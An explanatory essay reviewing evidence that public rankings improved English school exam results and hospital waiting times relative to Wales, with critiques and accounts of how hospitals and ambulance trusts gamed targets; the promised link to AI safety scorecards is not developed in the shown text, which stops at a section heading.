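# Bevan and Wilson on "naming and shaming" schools and hospitals, and what it implies for AI safety scorecards

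## What Bevan and Wilson set out to test

Naming and shaming, in public administration, means publishing comparisons of schools, hospitals or other bodies that show everyone which ones perform worst. Governments that do it hope the worst performers will improve. Bevan and Wilson (2013), in *Does ‘naming and shaming’ work for schools and hospitals?*, asked whether they do, and answered yes. They compared England, which publicly ranked both services in the early 2000s, with Wales, which chose not to. England did better on exam results at 16 and waiting times for hospital treatment, which both governments said they wanted to improve. Bevan and Wilson attribute this to the fear that people who run schools and hospitals have for their reputations. The same question now arises for scorecards that grade AI companies on safety, which the article does not cover.

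Gwyn Bevan was then Professor of Policy Analysis at the London School of Economics (LSE), and Deborah Wilson was Reader in Public Policy at the University of Bristol. Wilson had co-written the study of Welsh schools on which the article draws, and Bevan had co-written the study of hospital waiting times. According to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, Bevan also spent a secondment as a director at the Commission for Health Improvement, a new regulator of National Health Service (NHS) quality, and led its contribution to the star ratings that England gave its hospitals. Bevan therefore helped to build one of the two schemes the article evaluates, but the results rest on national administrative data, and he has also published research on how hospitals gamed the ratings by improving the measured result in ways that did not serve the measure's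 purpose.

### Two policy changes in opposite directions

Until 1999, England and Wales ran their schools and hospitals under similar laws, institutions and funding. Devolution then gave the new Welsh Assembly control of both services in Wales, while the government in London kept running them in England. Bevan and Wilson write, in a summary for Grace's collection *Benchmarking for improvement* (2013), that the Assembly wanted "clear red water" between its policies and London's.

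England and Wales remained similar in many other ways. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming and shaming*, show that health spending per head rose similarly in both countries for seven years from 2000–01. Bevan and Fasolo (2013), in *Models of governance of public services*, report about 17 pupils per secondary school teacher in each country in 2004, compared with about 13 in Scotland. These similarities make the episode a natural experiment, in which a policy difference that arose for reasons outside the study lets researchers compare those it affected with those it did not.

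England and Wales had both published school league tables since the early 1990s. Wales stopped in 2001 and England continued, so England is the comparison for schools. Neither country ranked its hospitals at the time of devolution. England then introduced annual ratings of zero to three stars and Wales did not, so Wales is the comparison for hospitals.

The reversal is useful because any reform, whatever its content, may disrupt people's work or spur them to do better. The country that changed its policy fell behind in one case and pulled ahead in the other, so disruption or novelty alone cannot explain both results. But the reversal does not rule out the influence of other differences between the countries. In both cases England ends up with the ranking and Wales without it, so anything else that helped English public services outpace Welsh ones after 2000 would push both results the same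 way.

### Difference-in-differences

Besley and colleagues estimate the effect on waiting times by a method called difference-in-differences, and the school study follows the same logic. The method takes the change over time in the group a policy affected and subtracts the change in the group it did not affect:

effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

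Suppose, using invented numbers, that Welsh pupils average 38 points before league tables are abolished in Wales and 41 after, while English pupils go from 40 to 46. Wales gained 3 points and England gained 6, so the estimated effect of abolition is 3 − 6 = −3 points. Someone who looked only at Wales would conclude that abolition helped, because scores rose. Comparing the two countries only in the later year would overstate the harm, because 2 points of the 5-point gap were already there. Comparing the gains removes that earlier gap, along with anything that raised scores equally in both countries, such as an easier exam.

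The estimate is right only if scores in the two countries would have changed by the same amount had neither changed its policy. In the example, Wales would have had to gain 6 points too, which nobody can observe. If Welsh scores would have risen by only 4 points even without abolition, the true effect of abolition is −1, and the method has overstated it threefold. Researchers can check whether the two countries' scores moved together before the policy change. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but still unproven.

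Besley and colleagues apply the method to individual NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. Their model has a separate constant for each trust, to account for lasting differences between trusts, and one for each year, to account for shocks common to both countries.

### Why people in public services work well

Bevan and Wilson treat each country's policy as an example of a model of governance, meaning a general way of getting public services to perform well. Each model makes an assumption about what motivates public servants. Some of their terms come from the policy scholar Julian Le Grand, who divided public servants into "knights", who act from altruism, and "knaves", who act from self-interest.

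The model that Bevan and Wilson call trust and altruism assumes that professionals are "knights" who are already doing their best. On this view, a failing hospital must lack money or knowledge, which the government should supply. Professionals like this model, and it costs little to monitor. But as Bevan, Evans and Nuti (2018) explain in *Reputations count*, governments that assume failure never comes from lack of effort end up rewarding failure with extra resources. In *Performance measurement of "knights" and "knaves"*, Bevan (2010) finds that the Welsh government made this assumption in its treatment of hospitals that missed their waiting-time targets.

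Under the choice and competition model, parents and patients compare providers and pick the better ones. Funding follows their choices, so a poor school or hospital loses income until it improves. Le Grand favoured this model because it gives both altruistic providers ("knights") and self-interested ones ("knaves") a reason to do well. It depends on users looking at the information and acting on it, and on good providers having room for them. Bevan and colleagues argue that patients mostly do not behave this way.

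Transparent public ranking is meant to work even if nobody switches provider, because it assumes that people who run services care about their reputations. Bevan and Fasolo offer two accounts of why this might be enough. In the first, the public remembers a simple ranking, managers feel answerable for it, and the threat of a bad reputation motivates them because people feel losses more keenly than gains. The second doesn't depend on how the public responds. People are ashamed to be publicly ranked bottom, and they act to stop feeling that way.

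Bevan and Fasolo add a fourth model, hierarchy and targets, in which managers respond to orders that carry rewards and punishments. England's star ratings combined this model with public ranking, and the chief executive of a zero-rated trust could lose their job. English league tables also mixed models. They informed parents' choice of school, and officials used them to set targets and identify failing schools.

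### Why ranking might work where publication had not

Governments and others had been publishing performance data for years, often with little effect. Besley and colleagues list studies that found publication alone had little impact in American health care, Norwegian primary schools, Dutch urban policy and the central governments of Norway and Britain. They also cite a review by the sociologist Ray Pawson of six schemes that named and shamed, including hospital report cards and public registers of sex offenders. Pawson judged only one effective, a British car theft index aimed at manufacturers. Later evidence cast doubt on his verdict on another of the six, the American inventory of toxic releases. Releases fell by 45 per cent over its first eight years, as public pressure focused on the worst polluters.

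Health care has the largest literature, and the effects it reports are patchy rather than absent. Fung, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Systematic Review*, reviewed studies of published data on patient care. According to HealthDay's report of their findings from 45 articles, publication prompted hospitals to do more work on quality, but its effect on which hospital patients chose was inconsistent, and there was too little research on patient safety to support a conclusion. Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of public release of performance data*, still called the evidence "inadequate to directly inform policy and practice". Prang, Maritz and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, suggest that results may differ because the published reports vary so much.

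Judith Hibbard, a health policy researcher at the University of Oregon, had already made that argument, based on an experiment in Wisconsin. In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative of employers that buys health care around the city of Madison, published *QualityCounts*, a report on 24 local hospitals. It compared each hospital's deaths and complications with the number expected for its mix of patients, and listed the best performers at the top under a band of colour. The Alliance placed the report in the Madison newspaper, and employers sent it to their workers' homes. For *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to get either a private report on their own performance or no report. They dropped seven hospitals for lack of usable data and, about nine months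 after publication, asked managers at the remaining 115 what they were doing to improve.

| Hospitals | Obstetric improvement activities (of 7) | Cardiac improvement activities (of 4) | Poor obstetric scorers working to reduce haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | 3.4 | 2.5 | 88% |
| Private report | 2.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| No report | 2.0 | 1.4 | 9% |

The last column is the most informative, although it covers only 34 hospitals. The hospitals themselves considered haemorrhage after delivery a major cause of low obstetric scores. Those that received a private report knew as much about their own results as those whose results were in the newspaper, but far fewer acted. Managers in the public group expected the report to affect their hospital's image but not its share of patients. They also resented the report, and rated the validity of its data at 2.1 out of 5, against 2.6 in the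 private group. Those with the worst scores had the lowest opinion of the data.

Hospitals reported all of this activity themselves. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, examined outcomes after two years. Of the eight hospitals in the public report that had started with worse-than-expected obstetric scores, only one still had them. Two-thirds of the poor scorers in the private group still scored poorly, as did almost as large a share of those in the group with no report. Insurance claims covering 2,234 hospital stays showed no movement of patients towards better hospitals. Before the report, 40 per cent of those surveyed could correctly name a low-rated hospital. Among people who had come across the report, 63 per cent could do so straight afterwards and 46 per cent two years later.

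This is good evidence that reputation was the motive, but it is weaker than later retellings suggest. The 24 public-report hospitals were the ones in the Alliance's area, and they may have been readier to respond because the Alliance had pressed them on quality before. Local doctors each worked with one hospital, so patients usually had to change doctor to change hospital, which alone could explain why nobody moved. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospital size in a second analysis, the public and private groups improved by about the same amount, and both improved more than the group with no report. The public group lost its lead in that analysis because one large hospital got worse after the public report. Leaving that hospital out restores the lead, but a result that depends on leaving out one hospital is fragile. Only the private-report and no-report groups were randomly assigned,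 and in that comparison the private report helped. Bevan and Fasolo treat the private report as a test of the altruism model and call it a weak driver of change. That seems fair for the activity figures, but less so for the adjusted outcomes.

Hibbard and colleagues concluded from the experiment that a report needs wide circulation, the prospect of another report within a year or two, and a layout that makes the best and worst performers immediately obvious. Bevan and several co-authors restate these three requirements as four conditions: the system must be a ranking, circulate widely, be easy for the public to understand, and be followed by later reports. Besley and colleagues judge that the star ratings met all four. Bevan and Fasolo think school league tables do too, although newspapers, not the government, rank the schools.

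The experiment did not test these conditions separately. *QualityCounts* met all of them, and no hospital appeared in a public report that was obscure or unranked. The condition about later reports concerns only an expectation, since the Alliance had not issued a second report by the time of the follow-up. New York State's published death rates for heart surgery suggest that a full ranking may not be essential. They flag only hospitals whose rates are statistically far from the average, yet Bevan and Fasolo count them as a case where reputational pressure worked, while noting that other researchers dispute the improvement. In 2010 Bevan gave a somewhat different list of conditions, which leaves out ranking and repetition but requires the information to be reliable and able to withstand criticism from the hospitals it covers.

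### The policy conclusions

Bevan and Wilson argue for reputation as the cause largely by ruling out other explanations. In their summary for Grace, they give two facts that count against parental choice: largely rural Wales gives parents few schools to choose from, and the effect of dropping league tables did not vary with the amount of local competition. For hospitals, they note that the harshest part of the regime seems to have become less prominent after its second year, as the emphasis moved to reputation. This argument is weaker, because managers who had seen colleagues dismissed may have continued to fear dismissal.

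In a University of Bristol policy briefing, *The success of ‘naming and shaming’*, Bevan and Wilson argue that governments need to do more than publish better comparative data, because providers also need an external incentive, which public ranking supplies by damaging the reputations of those at the bottom. The two British cases only partly support the claim that publishing data is not enough. Schools and councils in Wales kept using the data after the league tables were dropped, so the school comparison is between public ranking and private information rather than with unranked publication. The hospital case comes closer, since Wales had a public website showing likely waits at each hospital. The rest of the support for the claim comes from Wisconsin and the reviews.

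The briefing also suggests that, because providers that rank badly dislike rankings, governments may have to apply them, and perhaps disguise them, as part of a policy of choice and competition. Parents would be told that the tables exist to help them choose a school, while the tables would mainly work through their effect on head teachers. This advice is candid, but it seems inconsistent with a model that has "transparent" in its name. Bevan and colleagues later concluded that the English hospital regime got rapid results but was not politically sustainable.

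According to LSE's description of Bevan's research, targets with sanctions can work where they accurately measure something that matters and that providers cannot easily manipulate. LSE gives hospital waits, ambulance response times and school league tables as examples. In policing, by contrast, targets are only proxies for good work, and pressure to meet them can make the service worse.

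## Schools: Wales stops publishing league tables

In July 2001 the Welsh Assembly Government announced that it would stop publishing secondary school league tables. Newspapers ranked schools by one figure in the tables, the share of pupils with at least five GCSEs at grades A* to C. In *A natural experiment in school accountability*, Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010) attribute the decision mainly to the Assembly's wish to differ from the UK government, whose approach to public services it saw as "consumerist". The Assembly's consultation had also suggested that neither teachers nor the public supported the tables.

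Little else changed at the time. Pupils in both countries went on taking comparable exams at 16, inspectors still visited each school at least every six years, and Welsh councils still used the results to challenge schools. Some results were also still public. In 2010 the Welsh government's website carried figures for individual schools, and 12 of Cardiff's 17 secondary schools reported their own pass rates. The five that didn't had worse results than the local average. Wales lost the yearly public comparison, so the Welsh case partly tests ranking against unranked publication, as well as against private feedback to schools.

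### How the study compared the two countries

The announcement came after pupils had sat their GCSEs in summer 2001, so their teachers had worked all year expecting the results to appear in that November's tables. Burgess and colleagues count this cohort and the previous one as "before". Their "after" cohorts, from 2004 to 2008, chose their GCSE subjects once the tables had gone. They leave out 2002 and 2003 because those pupils had chosen their subjects under the old system.

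Welsh secondary schools are on average poorer, less ethnically diverse, more rural and worse funded than English ones. The researchers therefore paired each of 193 Welsh schools with an English school that had looked very similar before the change. They matched schools on exam results, recent trends in those results, pupil poverty, ethnicity, spending, population density and the number of other schools nearby.

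| Matched schools | England before | England after | Wales before | Wales after | Welsh gain minus English gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCSE points per pupil | 38.7 | 44.5 | 38.6 | 42.2 | −2.2 |
| Pupils with five good passes | 46.4% | 54.7% | 49.8% | 54.6% | −3.5 points |

Results rose in both countries, but faster in England. The matched Welsh schools started with a pass rate 3.4 percentage points higher than that of the English schools and ended level with them.

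The main estimates adjust these figures for lasting differences between schools and for changes in their intake, size and spending. They also control for each cohort's average score in the national tests at 14, so they measure progress between 14 and 16. After these adjustments, abolition lowered Welsh GCSE results by an average of 1.92 points per pupil. It also reduced the share of pupils with five good passes by 3.4 percentage points, or about six pupils in an average Welsh year group of 188.

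### How large the loss was

One point is one grade in one subject, and the average Welsh pupil had about 41 points in total. Burgess and colleagues describe the loss as 1.92 grades "per student per year". Burgess (2011), in *Abolishing school league tables in Wales*, explains it as a grade D rather than a B in one subject. Pupils in each cohort lost that much once, across all their GCSEs, not for every year they spent at school, and the losses did not build up from one cohort to the next.

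The fall of two grades is 0.23 of a standard deviation across schools but only 0.086 across pupils, because pupils' scores vary more than school averages. The standard deviation in Wales is about 8 points for school averages, and the paper's figures imply about 22 for individual pupils. Burgess and colleagues call the effect substantial and liken it to raising class sizes from 30 to 38. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), in a 2024 report on Welsh education, calls it small. Both descriptions seem fair, because two grades is a modest loss for a pupil but a large effect to get from publishing exam results that already exist.

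The journal version, Burgess, Wilson and Worth's *A natural experiment in school accountability* (2013), reports the same pattern in its abstract and adds that effectiveness fell "relative to England". The University of Bristol's *Raising attainment in schools*, which describes the research's influence and cites the journal article, still puts the loss at about two grades.

The estimate is less certain than this consistency suggests. Its standard error implies a range of roughly 0.9 to 3.0 points. When Burgess and colleagues combine the data into one "before" period and one "after" period, a standard guard against overstated precision, the loss shrinks to 1.2 points. Their calculation also treats local councils as separate pieces of evidence, although a single government decision applied to all the Welsh ones, so it can't account for other events that affected every Welsh school at once.

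The loss also varied a lot by year. There was none for the 2004 cohort, then a gap of 2.1 points in 2005, 3.9 in 2006, 2.6 in 2007 and 2.0 in 2008. An explanation based on reputation does not easily account for this delay, because Welsh head teachers had nothing to fear from the tables after 2001. Perhaps schools took a few years to slacken, or perhaps something else began to matter in 2005.

New vocational qualifications are one possible explanation. They counted towards GCSE totals, and England introduced them in 2005, two years before Wales. Burgess and colleagues accept that they may have contributed to the yearly pattern, but not that they explain the loss. In 2006 the new qualifications supplied only 4.3 per cent of points for English pupils of middling attainment, though that is still nearly two points out of about 45. Because they replaced older qualifications, they could have changed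 the totals only if they were scored more or less generously. A gap of two points also remained in 2008, after Wales had introduced them too.

### Which schools lost, and why

Schools whose pupils had the lowest attainment at 14 lost the most. The bottom quarter lost 3.2 points per pupil, the middle half about 2, and the top quarter 0.7. The loss in the top quarter is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the data are also compatible with a loss of about two points. Dividing schools by poverty gives almost identical numbers, with the poorest quarter losing 3.1 points. Burgess and colleagues conclude that abolishing the tables increased inequality as well as lowering average results.

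They admit that parental choice could explain the result for top schools, since popular schools are full anyway and losing the tables would not change their incentives. Reputation explains the result equally well, because a school at the top of a table has little to be ashamed of.

Local competition, which Bevan and Wilson use in their case against parental choice, is a better way to distinguish the two explanations. If league tables worked by letting parents choose other schools, abolishing them should have done the most harm where other schools were nearby. Burgess and colleagues counted the secondary schools within five kilometres of each school. Among the matched schools, the loss was between 1.5 and 2.3 points at every level of competition, with no significant differences between levels. In the full sample of 2,583 schools, the effect did vary with competition, but contrary to the choice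 explanation, Welsh schools with the most competitors nearby gained slightly on English ones.

The timing also shows that the losses of 2005 to 2007 cannot have come from children ending up at different schools, because pupils who took GCSEs up to 2007 had applied to secondary school while recent tables were still available. The study found no systematic change in how pupils were spread across schools by poverty or ability, though critics of league tables might have hoped the policy would make schools more mixed.

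Gaming could also have produced the gap, if English schools kept gaming the tables while Welsh schools stopped. Newspapers ranked schools by pass rate, so a school could climb by concentrating on pupils close to a grade C. If that explained the gap, abolition should have reduced the pass rate much more than average points, which newspapers did not use to rank schools. The two losses were nearly the same size, at 0.24 and 0.23 of a school-level standard deviation, which is good evidence against that form of gaming. It is weaker evidence against another form, entering pupils for easy vocational qualifications, because these raised both figures. The IFS, citing a 2011 government review, describes the returns to England's vocational GCSEs of the 2000s as "pretty weak".

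Burgess and colleagues suggest that public embarrassment was the main cause, since choice and gaming were less likely explanations and Welsh officials were still monitoring schools. In his own summary, Burgess writes that weak schools in Wales could "hide" and "coast" while similar ones in England were under great pressure. He also says that choice played a part.

The argument from official monitoring is the weakest step, because officials may press a school harder when the public can see its results. A study by the economists Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond, cited by Burgess and colleagues, gives some reason to think so. It found that school accountability raised test scores only in American states that attached direct consequences to poor performance, such as vouchers for private schools.

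### Other explanations for the Welsh decline

Soon after the working paper appeared, the education journalist Warwick Mansell made a related objection in *It is perilous to say league tables improve results* (2010), published in the teachers' magazine Tes. He argued that league tables were one part of an English system that also included inspection, government pressure and performance pay, and that English policy had changed constantly in these years. Any of this might have raised results. He also complained that the paper measured only exam results but was written as if schools had improved in general. The paper does say that it has no evidence on wider educational aims or on teachers' morale, but its conclusions are less careful.

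They could check only some of the other English reforms. One was the Literacy Hour, which English primary schools introduced in 1998. It is unlikely to have caused the gap. The study controls for attainment at 14, and earlier research had found that the Literacy Hour helped only in urban areas, while the matched schools are largely rural. In addition, the first pupils to experience it were the 2004 cohort, which shows no gap.

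In 2016 the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and George Leckie objected that Burgess and colleagues had used school averages instead of following individual pupils. Burgess and colleagues had no alternative, because Wales had no linked pupil records for the years before it stopped publishing league tables. Where pupil records do exist, measures of school progress based on averages correlate with the usual pupil-based measures at above 0.9. This suggests that the method compares schools well in a given year, but it doesn't show that the method tracks change over time equally well in both countries.

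Goldstein and Leckie's more important point was that Wales had also abolished national tests for younger pupils, so Welsh teenagers might have done worse at GCSE because they had less practice at sitting tests. In his slides *Trends in examination performance*, Goldstein dates the end of both the tests and the league tables to "around 2003". If that were right, nobody could separate the effects of the two changes.

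But the working paper gives different dates. Wales stopped external tests at 11 in 2005 and at 14 in 2006. Every cohort in the study was therefore old enough to have taken the tests at 11, and only the 2008 cohort missed those at 14. Lack of practice cannot explain the gaps in 2005, 2006 and 2007, and the gap was smaller in 2008 than in either of the previous two years.

Ending the tests may still have hurt later Welsh cohorts. Regan-Stansfield (2018), in *Essays on the Economics of Education*, studied English pupils whose primary schools boycotted the tests at 11 in 2010. These pupils had prepared for the tests but did not take them, and they did worse at 14 and 16 than pupils elsewhere. A lack of practice cannot explain their results, and Regan-Stansfield discusses the targets that schools set for pupils. Welsh children who missed the tests at 11 reached their GCSEs from about 2010, which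 was too late to affect the study, though it could affect any later comparison of the two countries.

Goldstein and Leckie also asked whether exam standards in Wales and England had diverged. Most Welsh pupils took GCSEs set by WJEC, the Welsh examination board. Goldstein explains that boards had used pupils' test scores at 11 to keep their grades comparable, but could not do this after 2002. If WJEC had become stricter, Welsh results would have fallen without pupils learning any less.

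Goldstein could test this because many English schools also used WJEC. Between 2007 and 2011, the average GCSE English score among WJEC candidates rose from 38.1 to 39.8 in England but fell from 38.0 to 35.4 in Wales. Since the same board produced opposite trends in the two countries, drift between boards was not a major explanation, and Goldstein concluded that the Welsh decline was real. His analysis covers one subject and overlaps with the original study only in 2007 and 2008, but it removes what would have been a serious problem for that study.

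The most puzzling evidence comes from primary schools. Wales had never published league tables for them and England continued to, so neither country changed its policy in 2001. If Welsh schools had been falling behind for a general reason connected with devolution, primary schools should have fallen behind too. Burgess and colleagues found that Welsh primary schools instead made large gains on English ones. Subtracting the primary change from the secondary change gives an apparent effect of about one standard deviation, mostly because of the primary gain.

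Taken at face value, this counts against a general Welsh decline. But a large effect where no policy changed suggests that the primary measure is unreliable. The authors give the gain little weight because it rests on teachers' own assessments, which external tests still checked in England after 2005 but not in Wales. It would be unwise to treat the comparison as support for the main result, though it does not refute it.

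### What Wales did next

The working paper led BBC Wales's evening news on 2 November 2010. According to Burgess, the Welsh government told people to wait for the next results from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. Those results showed Wales falling further behind England. Leighton Andrews, the education minister, spoke of "systemic failure", and in February 2011 he announced a national system for grading schools. David Reynolds, an adviser to the Welsh government, later called the research "quite seminal" in a statement that the University of Bristol used to demonstrate its influence on policy.

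Burgess also took the PISA results as evidence that Welsh schools had not given up exam grades in return for broader learning. The results support that, but a decline between 2006 and 2009 cannot show that the problem started in 2001.

In December 2011, ten years after abolishing league tables, Wales began publicly identifying its weakest schools again through a new system called banding. It placed secondary schools in one of five bands according to their performance and progress relative to other schools (Hughes 2013, *School banding*). Tes reported that banding used more kinds of data than the English tables, but the gap between the bottom of one band and the top of the next could be very small.

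No study comparable to the one on abolition seems to have measured the effect of this reversal. Of the 79 schools in the bottom two bands in 2011, 61 improved their pass rate the following year, but schools picked out for bad results tend to do better next time whether or not anyone shames them. The University of Bristol expected banding to narrow the gap between rich and poor pupils. The IFS found that the gap in Wales hardly changed between 2009 and 2019, when disadvantaged pupils were 22 to 23 months behind their classmates, compared with 18 months in England.

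Wales replaced banding with a more general system of school categories around 2014, and has since abolished that too. By 2024, according to the IFS, schools evaluated themselves, inspectors no longer gave single-word verdicts, and the government did little to encourage comparisons between schools. The IFS blamed Wales's low results partly on weak external accountability and limited use of data. It recommended report cards for individual schools, without a return to league tables.

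Welsh PISA scores rose for some years after 2012 and then fell sharply. In maths, Wales scored 487 in 2018 and 466 in 2022, according to the Welsh Government, and 456 in 2025, against 492 in England, according to the Cambrian News. The fall is consistent with the idea that league tables had helped, but the pandemic happened over the same period. Scotland and Northern Ireland have also abolished league tables, and both outscored Wales in maths, reading and science in 2025, so the lack of tables cannot by itself explain why Wales came last. When the results came out in September 2026, the Welsh Government (2026) promised schools no "knee-jerk response".

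## Hospitals: England introduces star ratings

England's star ratings began in 2001, the year Wales abandoned school league tables. At first they covered only acute trusts, which run general hospitals. The government extended the ratings to ambulance services in 2002 and to all other NHS trusts in 2003, and ended them after 2005.

### How a trust earned its stars

Ratings depended most on nine key targets, six for waiting times and the others for financial balance, cleanliness and the working lives of staff. A "balanced scorecard" of about 40 indicators included death rates, readmissions, surveys of patients and staff, and more waiting-time targets. Inspectors also judged how well each trust managed the quality of its care. According to Bevan and colleagues, a trust that failed its inspection or missed more than one key target got no stars, and a trust that did well on everything got three.

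Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, give the exact scoring for ambulance trusts in the final year. A trust received two penalty points for narrowly missing a key target and six for missing it badly. Four points left it with one star and six with none, so a single bad miss was enough to lose every star. Bevan and Hamblin also acknowledge that the rules separating two stars from three were so complicated that a trust could struggle to see why its grade had changed.

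The most prominent target for hospitals was a maximum wait for planned admission. The limit fell by three months a year, from 18 months in March 2001 to nine months in March 2004, and was due to reach six months by the end of 2005. In the first year the target applied only at the end of March, so a hospital could pass by clearing its overlong waits in time for that one day. From 2002–03, officials totalled the breaches at the end of every month.

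Wales dropped its waiting-time targets after devolution and then brought in looser ones. In 2005 the longest permitted wait for admission was 78 weeks in Wales and 26 in England. The Welsh government let some trusts breach their targets without telling the public. It also set 104 targets in 2003–04, and managers were unsure which took priority. The Auditor General for Wales reported in 2005 that managers thought the system "rewarded failure", because trusts with long waits expected extra money.

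This makes Wales an awkward comparison, because some of the gap between the two countries may come from bad incentives in Wales rather than good ones in England.

### What happened to waiting lists

Besley and colleagues used the waiting lists of 159 English and 12 Welsh trusts at the end of every quarter from June 1999 to March 2006. They sorted patients into three-month bands by how long they had waited so far. For each band, they estimated the effect of the English target by difference-in-differences, allowing Welsh lists to follow their own steady trend.

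| Length of wait | Target took effect in England | Patients in the median English trust, June 1999 | Estimated effect on patients per trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 18 months | March 2001 | 0 | −192 |
| 15 to 18 months | March 2002 | 33 | −191 |
| 12 to 15 months | March 2003 | 153 | −194 |
| 9 to 12 months | March 2004 | 406 | −273 |

On these estimates, the first three targets reduced the number of patients waiting beyond the limit to zero in a median trust. The nine-month target reduced the number waiting nine to 12 months by 67 per cent. Hospitals had prepared for it, and that group was already shrinking when the 15- and 12-month targets came in. When Besley and colleagues allow for this earlier fall, they estimate that the nine-month target also reduced the number in that group to zero.

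The top row of the table is misleading on its own. England had had an 18-month limit since 1995, though without serious penalties, and by 1999 its median trust had no patients waiting that long, while Welsh trusts averaged 221 each. Since the typical English trust had no such patients to begin with, the estimated reduction of 192 must reflect Welsh lists getting longer. The bottom two rows are better evidence that English hospitals improved, because English trusts had many patients in those categories in 1999 and almost none when the targets took effect.

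The two countries also counted referrals differently, with Welsh lists including all of them and English lists only those from GPs and dentists. This difference does not distort the estimates if it stayed constant. But, as in the school study, one government's decisions applied to the whole Welsh group, so the estimates probably look more precise than they are.

### Did other patients wait longer?

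Besley and colleagues also found that more patients had shorter waits. After the 18-month target took effect, English trusts each had about 370 more patients waiting six to nine months than the Welsh comparison would predict, and about 400 more waiting three to six months. The 15-month target added roughly another 190 and 300 to these groups. The numbers would not have risen if hospitals had only treated more of the patients who had waited longest. Besley and colleagues infer that hospitals made room for patients near the limit by delaying others whom they would once have treated within six months.

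They calculate that, without this delay, the average wait would have been up to a month shorter in the first two years of star ratings. The effect had disappeared by the fourth year.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, explain why targets invite this sort of behaviour. A target puts pressure on those who fall short of it, but anyone doing better can slip back towards it without penalty. They compare the English system, which they call "targets and terror", with production targets in the Soviet Union, where managers also avoided beating a target by much because planners would raise the next one. The NHS limited both problems by announcing its targets years ahead and tightening them annually. A hospital gained little by making a patient wait almost 12 months if the limit was about to fall to nine.

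The extra patients with shorter waits might also have been people who would not previously have joined the list. A count of people on the list does not show how many of them are such patients and how many the hospital has held back. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) avoided this problem by using records of how long patients had waited when they were admitted. It compared England with Scotland, which had waiting-time targets but did not publish each hospital's performance or penalise its managers.

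Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days between 1997 and 2004, and the 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, fell by 55 days. The shortest waits rose by only about a day. English hospitals also added 8 per cent more patients to their lists, relative to Scotland, and admitted 11 per cent more. This suggests that new patients account for at least some of what Besley and colleagues interpreted as delay, although their study compared England with Wales and covered different years.

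Propper and colleagues found no good evidence that hospitals treated patients in the wrong order. The share of urgent patients admitted within two weeks did fall in England relative to Scotland, but the two countries had started to diverge before devolution. *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a critical history of NHS waiting policy, gives a harsher account, in which hospitals met the targets by distorting clinical priorities and did little extra work. The two accounts disagree less about extra work than they seem to, because English admissions were roughly level for most of the period after 2000 while Scottish ones fell, so England could do 11 per cent better than Scotland without doing much more.

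Hospitals did manage their lists in another way, by suspending patients who were unfit or unavailable, which paused the count of their waiting time, or by removing them from the list altogether. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each English hospital by the share of its patients who would breach the target unless treated that quarter. For every extra percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients in the quarter, removed 14 more from the list and suspended eight more. Death rates did not rise with the pressure, so the researchers think the removals and suspensions were probably harmless. But their data cover only patients whom hospitals treated, and some of those removed may never have had treatment.

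### How far to trust the cross-border comparisons

The death rate within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points in England relative to Scotland, against an average of 15.8 per cent. Propper and colleagues take this as a sign that the targets did not damage care. But people having heart attacks do not join a waiting list, so something other than the waiting targets may have improved their care in England, and it may have helped to shorten waits too.

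The results for individual English hospitals are valuable because they do not depend on a comparison with Scotland. Hospitals closer to breaching the targets admitted more patients, as one would expect if the targets were working.

England also started from a worse position than Scotland and had more room to improve. The estimates imply that England's average wait was about 26 days longer than Scotland's before the policy and still about 14 days longer over the four years after it. Besley and colleagues describe English performance as "transformed", which fits the longest waits much better than the average wait.

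Published statistics are a poor guide to what happened outside England. According to Bevan and Hamblin, Scotland left large numbers of waiting patients out of its figures, and the Office for National Statistics stopped publishing hospital waits for the whole UK after 2003. The Health Foundation's *Has devolution improved NHS performance?* (2014) warned that comparisons were becoming harder as each country defined its data differently. It described a study of 22 indicators in which no country's mix of policies consistently produced faster improvement, though clear targets with strong performance management were a possible exception.

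### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

England and Wales both set ambulance services a target for 2001 of arriving within eight minutes at 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. Bevan and Hamblin report that only three of 32 English trusts met it in 2000–01, before star ratings covered ambulances, and 26 of 31 did in 2004–05. Wales as a whole never met it. The Welsh government lowered the target to 65 and then 60 per cent, and the service missed those as well.

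The ratings did not include the number of less urgent calls that English ambulances reached within eight minutes, and that measure hardly improved. This is good evidence that the ratings changed what trusts did, but it also shows that their effect was narrow.

Some of the improvement was false. When the Commission for Health Improvement, the regulator that ran the inspections, plotted response times, some trusts had a spike in calls at eight minutes and a sudden drop just after it, instead of the smooth decline it expected. Staff had been "correcting" times of slightly more than eight minutes, and the commission found this in about a third of English trusts. It estimated that the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's performance by no more than 6 per cent, compared with total improvements of up to 20 per cent.

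Other forms of gaming are harder to measure. Trusts decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the proportion of calls they put in that category varied fivefold between trusts. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, though the commission found hard evidence of this only once.

Even after the commission had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, its control room changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Besley and colleagues say a weakness of star ratings was the lack of a systematic audit to counter gaming, though they suggest that inspections and the wider set of indicators gave some protection against hospitals neglecting other care. Bevan and Hamblin are more critical of the government, and wonder whether it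 wanted better reported figures "regardless of what was actually happening".

### Reputation or dismissal

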